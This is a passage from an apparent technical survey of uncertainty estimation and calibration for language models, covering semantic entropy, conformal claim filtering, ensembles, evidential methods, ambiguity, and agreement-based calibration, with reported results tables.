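The second step depends on the model that judges the pairs. In the 2023 study, its judgements matched human labels for 92.7% of the hand-checked answers to trivia questions. Context can still cause errors. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when a television service was launched. The clustering put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, which led to an estimate of uncertainty where there was probably none.

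On trivia questions, ten sampled answers from a model with 30 billion parameters averaged 3.89 distinct meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy ranked wrong answers above right ones with an AUROC of 0.83. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models on five sets of questions, including biology and arithmetic problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.687 for a classifier trained to predict mistakes from the network's internal state. Unlike semantic entropy, the classifier depends on a training set, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset.

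These results concern older models, and a newer comparison found almost no advantage for semantic entropy. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 uncertainty measures on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It scored each measure by how much accuracy improved when the most uncertain answers were discarded, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. On questions with one correct answer, semantic entropy scored 0.589 and entropy over strings scored 0.587. Length-corrected entropy over strings, which is closer to the comparison used in 2024, scored 0.561. If the answers varied little in wording, grouping them by meaning would change little, which would explain the near-tie.

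A more basic limitation is that semantic entropy can't detect an error the model repeats. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They don't claim to detect misconceptions learned from the training text or systematic failures of reasoning. Drawing more samples doesn't help with these errors, because the samples already show accurately that the model's answer is stable.

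### Calibration over meanings

Kuhn and colleagues considered the Brier score intractable for free text, because it requires the total probability of every possible way to state the correct answer. When answers are short, the share of sampled answers with a given meaning estimates that meaning's total probability without a list of wordings. If there are two possible meanings and the model gives one of them probability $q$, estimating $q$ from $M$ samples raises the expected Brier score by $2q(1-q)/M$. For $q=0.8$, that is 0.032 with 10 samples and 0.006 with 50. The main obstacle for short answers is therefore the computation that sampling requires.

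Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each mathematics or trivia question, reduced each to a short final answer, and took the most common answer's share as the confidence. Base models of all sizes were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the training loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its preferred meaning on a group of questions and right on 60% of them. With two possible meanings, its average NLL is 0.696. Lowering the confidence to 60% would reduce that to 0.673, so training should already have found this improvement if it is easy to learn. To make the change, the model must adjust its first token according to how likely it is to end up with each answer. Good calibration therefore requires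 the model to be able to predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration is equivalent to the absence of such easy improvements, but they only partly prove that training removes them. An experiment supports the idea, since models that could easily learn to predict their own answers with a little extra training also tended to be better calibrated.

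The explanation applies only to training with a proper scoring rule, and chat models are also trained with rewards for answers that people prefer or that pass a check. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. After further training on preferences between pairs of answers, the third version was significantly miscalibrated. Chat models were typically overconfident.

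Letting a base model reason step by step before answering had the opposite effect on mathematics problems, making the model underconfident. The most common final answer was nearly always right, but often only a modest majority of the samples agreed on it. Ensembles of calibrated networks are underconfident for a similar reason, since voting raises accuracy without raising average agreement. Recalibration on held-out questions can correct either error, but developers have to repeat it whenever they retrain the model or change how it reasons.

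### Answers with many claims

A two-paragraph biography has no single correct label, so its calibration depends on whether one scores individual claims or the whole text, and that choice depends on what the user needs. If a biography contains twenty claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, and errors are independent, then on average 95% of the claims are true, but only 36% of such biographies contain no errors ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). A stated confidence of 95% would be calibrated for claims but badly overconfident for whole biographies.

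A person or model also has to judge whether each claim is true, and the judge's mistakes affect the measured calibration error. Suppose a model is 90% confident in every claim and right on 90% of them, and the judge mislabels 5% of true claims and 5% of false ones. The measured accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$, so this perfectly calibrated model appears to have an ECE of 0.04. If the judge is another language model with the same misconceptions, the measured error may instead be too small.

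Semantic entropy needs an extra step for long answers, because two samples of a biography may cover different parts of a life. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, drew three new answers to each question, and computed the semantic entropy of those answers and the original claim. The average entropy over a claim's questions ranked true and false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The study covers few people and one old model, but it shows that semantic entropy can score the claims in a long answer separately.

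Conformal prediction can then supply a threshold for removing doubtful claims. Every claim gets a confidence score. For each of $n$ held-out answers, the method records the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if there is none. The threshold $Q$ is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of these $n$ values. The method then keeps only the claims in a new answer that score above $Q$.

Suppose the nine held-out values are 0, 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, and the target is 80%. Then $Q$ is the eighth value, 0.60. If a new answer has claims with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.40, only the first two remain. By the same argument as for intervals, the filtered answer has at least an 80% chance of containing no false claim if the new question is exchangeable with the held-out ones.

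This guarantee does not ensure that an answer is useful, because even an empty answer contains no false claims. If the model states many falsehoods with high confidence, $Q$ will be high and the filter will also remove most of the true claims. Removing a sentence can also leave the next one without a subject. The share of claims the filter keeps is therefore as important as the guarantee. The method also requires checking every claim in the held-out answers, and changing the kind of question breaks exchangeability, just as changing the kind of image does.

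### One model sampled many times

Sampling ten answers from one model measures something different from taking one answer from each of ten ensemble members. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that semantic entropy is exactly the aleatoric term of the usual entropy split, computed for one given model. The epistemic term requires an average over many plausible models, which is hard to estimate for networks with billions of weights.

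The label "aleatoric" is misleading here. If every member of an ensemble is asked for Australia's capital and gives Canberra and Sydney a probability of 0.5 each, the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty classes all the uncertainty as aleatoric, meaning irreducible. Yet looking up the answer would remove it. A single language model can express ignorance of a fact by spreading probability over several answers, which is why semantic entropy detects some missing knowledge. But a single model can't show whether another equally good model would have given a different answer.

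Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, trained ten networks from separate random starts to translate English into German, and another ten to translate it into French. Combining each set into an ensemble raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 28.8 to 30.1 for German and from 45.4 to 46.5 for French. In speech recognition, an ensemble of six cut the word error rate on clear recordings from 5.6% to 4.2%.

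The members of an ensemble can be combined over the whole string or at each token, a choice that doesn't arise with images. Suppose one network gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.1. Averaging the probabilities of the whole string gives $(0.81+0.01)/2 = 0.41$. Averaging at each token and then multiplying gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Only the first method assumes that one of the networks produced the whole string. The second gave slightly better translations, perhaps because the search for a good translation also works token by token.

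Malinin and Gales then gave the English-to-German networks unfamiliar inputs. They compared the total entropy with a measure of disagreement, the average KL divergence from the ensemble's prediction to each member's. Both came from the same five candidate translations per input. The AUROC values were:

| Unfamiliar input | Total entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of books read aloud | 0.741 | 0.750 |
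| English with shuffled words | 0.827 | 0.965 |
| French | 0.217 | 0.796 |
| German | 0.349 | 0.892 |

When the input was French or German, the networks often copied it word for word with high confidence, so total entropy was lower than for ordinary English and its AUROC for detecting French and German inputs fell well below chance. Disagreement among the networks still identified most of these inputs, which is good evidence that an ensemble of text models can contain information that a single predictive distribution lacks. Total entropy was better at finding poor translations of familiar English, with a ranking score of 0.458 against 0.289 for disagreement. The weather models of 2021 showed the same pattern.

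### Copies that share their pretraining

Training ten translation networks was practical, but pretraining ten separate language models usually is not. Kuhn and colleagues expected an ensemble to improve their results but left it out because it required too much computing. Unlimited computing would remove this obstacle.

A cheaper option starts from one pretrained model and fine-tunes several copies, changing each weight matrix $W$ only by adding a low-rank product:

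$$W_m = W + B_m A_m$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, $B_m$ might have eight columns and $A_m$ eight rows. Each copy then adds 65,536 numbers to a matrix of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. Each copy therefore needs little extra storage, but it still needs its own pass for each prediction.

Fine-tuned copies of a language model share everything the model learned in pretraining. Averaging the copies doesn't remove a shared error and their spread doesn't reveal it, just as when noisy training labels mislead every member of an ensemble. If the pretraining text taught the model that Sydney is the capital of Australia, all the copies will probably repeat it. Experiments on images are consistent with this. Ensembles that shared a frozen satellite-image encoder did not remove most of the calibration error on cloudy images, and BatchEnsemble members on CIFAR-10 made nearly identical predictions.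 Neither experiment tested language models directly, and fine-tuned copies may still be useful for a narrow task where most of the uncertainty comes from the fine-tuning data.

### Evidential outputs for language models

Evidential methods need only one pass, and they apply fairly directly to multiple-choice questions, where each option can have its own Dirichlet parameter. Xie and colleagues use two as baselines: the original 2018 method and IB-EDL, a 2025 version that suppresses excessive evidence in fine-tuned language models. A known objection to both is that a loss based on single labels can't train a network to estimate its epistemic uncertainty.

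The large vocabulary of free text is another problem for evidential networks. With 100,000 tokens and the usual prior count of 1 for each, evidence of 1,000 for one token gives that token a probability of $1001/101000$, or about 1%. A smaller prior count would correct this, but the Dirichlet would still describe uncertainty about the next token rather than about the answer. For example, a model asked to name a capital city may give "The" and "It's" similar probabilities as the first word, even if nearly all the answers it could generate name the same city.

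*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies evidential learning to language models whose internals are hidden, and interprets the four combinations of high and low aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. High aleatoric with low epistemic uncertainty means that the model has learned several reasonable answers. Low aleatoric with high epistemic uncertainty means that the model is confident despite a gap in what it has learned. A method that reliably identified this second case would catch errors that semantic entropy misses. But answers from one model don't show how a differently trained model would answer, so it is unclear what training signal would let an evidential network detect the gap. Distillation from an ensemble would provide answers from differently trained models.

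### Questions with more than one reading

An image classifier gets a complete input, whereas people often ask questions that leave out a necessary detail. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of asking when the first Harry Potter film came out without saying in which country. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, are ambiguous.

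Suppose a question has two readings with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the model knows the answer to each. The answer then has an entropy of 0.97 bits. This uncertainty is aleatoric because more training data would not reduce it, but it is also epistemic because one follow-up question to the user would remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the distinction depends on whether the system can still ask the user questions. They want research on systems that detect missing information, ask for it and explain the remaining possibilities in words. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several papers with the shared conclusion that the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is insufficient for interactive systems.

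Kirchhof and colleagues also present counterarguments to their position. The two terms remain useful during training, when developers choose which examples to label, and a number is more convenient than an explanation when another program has to accept or reject an answer. It seems reasonable to keep the numbers and treat ambiguity as a separate quantity.

Goloburda and colleagues measured how much these distinctions matter, using 539 triplets of related questions. One question in each triplet has a single answer. Another accepts any of several, as in naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third omits details, so the only correct response is to ask for clarification. GPT-5 wrote the variants and people checked them. The ranking scores, averaged over the five models, were:

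| Measure | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 measures scored lower on the full mixture than on questions with one answer. Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with similarity of meaning, was the best measure for questions with one answer, but lost about 40% of its score on the full mixture. If a model names each of five desert animals with a probability of 0.2, its semantic entropy is 2.3 bits, although every answer is right. One could add up the probabilities of all the valid answers, but this requires knowing those answers in advance.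 Ambiguous questions carry the opposite risk, because the model may answer confidently based on only one reading.

Checking how answers vary across different readings of a question doesn't fully solve the problem of detecting ambiguity. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) identifies two failures. Answers can differ between rewordings that mean the same thing, which exaggerates the ambiguity, or different readings can lead to the same answer, which hides it. For example, the first Harry Potter film opened in Britain and the United States on the same day, so a model asked for the release date in each country would give the same answer, and the check would miss that the original question didn't name a country. The paper proposes measuring uncertainty over the possible interpretations without generating any answers. This detected ambiguity better than answer-based methods and used far fewer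 output tokens. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a study of medical questions, argues that a system for patients must also measure ambiguity within the time allowed for a response.

### Shift from an unknown starting point

Ovadia and colleagues could define dataset shift precisely because they knew every photograph their networks had trained on. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as general-purpose systems pretrained on massive and diverse data. Outside researchers usually can't inspect those data, so they don't know whether a question is unfamiliar to the model, or whether a supposedly new test question appeared in the training text.

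Access to the data would solve only part of the problem. A question about a village's first mayor may use the same words and grammar as thousands of common questions, yet depend on a fact that occurs in one document or in none. A density estimate based on the text would be high, as it would for a familiar question. For a similar reason, the probability of a DNA fragment was a poor guide to whether it came from unknown bacteria. Weighting for covariate shift would also help little here, because it needs the ratio of two input densities.

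However, recalibration can be tested under shift without knowing how the test questions differ from the pretraining data. One can fit the correction on one set of questions and test it on another that differs in a known way, such as language or subject. This reproduces the design of the 2019 test, but only for the recalibration step.

### Calibration from two answers per question

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, ran such a test on a method that needs no correct answers. It predicts self-consistency, the chance that a second sampled answer would agree with the first:

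1. For each unlabelled question, sample two answers and record 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't.
2. On half of the questions, train a simple classifier to predict agreement from the language model's internal state after the first answer. (Alternatively, use the answer's token probability as the score and skip this step.)
3. On the remaining questions, use isotonic regression to turn the score into a calibrated probability of agreement.
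4. In use, generate one answer and report that probability as the confidence.

A single comparison is very noisy, since an answer with a self-consistency of 0.8 yields a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 otherwise. But if 100 questions with similar scores all have a self-consistency near 0.8, the average of their comparisons has a standard error of about 0.04. Pooling questions therefore removes the need to sample each one many times.

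Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and trivia questions, in 36 combinations of model and dataset. They scored confidence against whether the answer was actually correct. (Their Brier scores appear to count the event once, so they need doubling for comparison with sums over both outcomes.)

| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
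|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Agreement method, token probability as score | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Agreement method, trained score | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Share of 100 sampled answers that agree | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Same method trained on correct answers | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

Two samples per calibration question more than halved the ECE of the token probabilities. The table also shows why proper scoring rules are still needed. The agreement method has a slightly lower ECE than drawing 100 samples per question, but a much worse Brier score and AUROC. Confidence based on a weak score groups questions where agreement overstates accuracy with questions where it understates accuracy, and those errors partly cancel. The same cancellation occurs in wide ECE bins.

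Proper scoring rules carry over to free text when each answer is treated as a yes-or-no event: whether a judge accepts it as correct. The Brier score, NLL and isotonic regression then work as they do for any two-class problem. Scoring only that event discards the probabilities of answers the model did not give.

For the tests under shift, Zollo and colleagues fitted the method on one group of languages and tested it on another, or moved it between datasets of the same general kind. The ECE values were:

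| Change between fitting and testing | Token probability | Agreement, token probability as score | Agreement, trained score | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of mathematics problems | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| Mathematics dataset | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| Question-answering dataset | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

The trained score helped in every case, but hardly at all between the two mathematics datasets. Recalibrating the token probabilities made them worse there, much as temperature scaling had on the scrambled click data in 2019. The relation between token probability and agreement evidently differed between the two datasets. Sampling 100 answers to the new question held up best, probably because it needs no fitted correction.

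Selective answering also carries over, because it requires only a score that ranks answers and a way to judge them afterwards, not a list of possible answers. When Zollo and colleagues withheld the least confident answers, at rates from 5% to 90%, the trained score raised the accuracy of the remaining answers more than token probabilities or stated confidence did. The average trained score also stayed close to the actual accuracy for both the remaining and the withheld answers.

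Like semantic entropy, the method can miss errors that a model repeats consistently, because its guarantee concerns agreement and not correctness. Without any shift, using an answer's share of 100 samples as its confidence gave an ECE of 0.037 on mathematics and 0.144 on question answering. With that many samples, little of the second figure can be sampling noise. It mostly reflects a mismatch between how often a model repeats an answer and how often the answer is right, which more samples from the same model would not remove.
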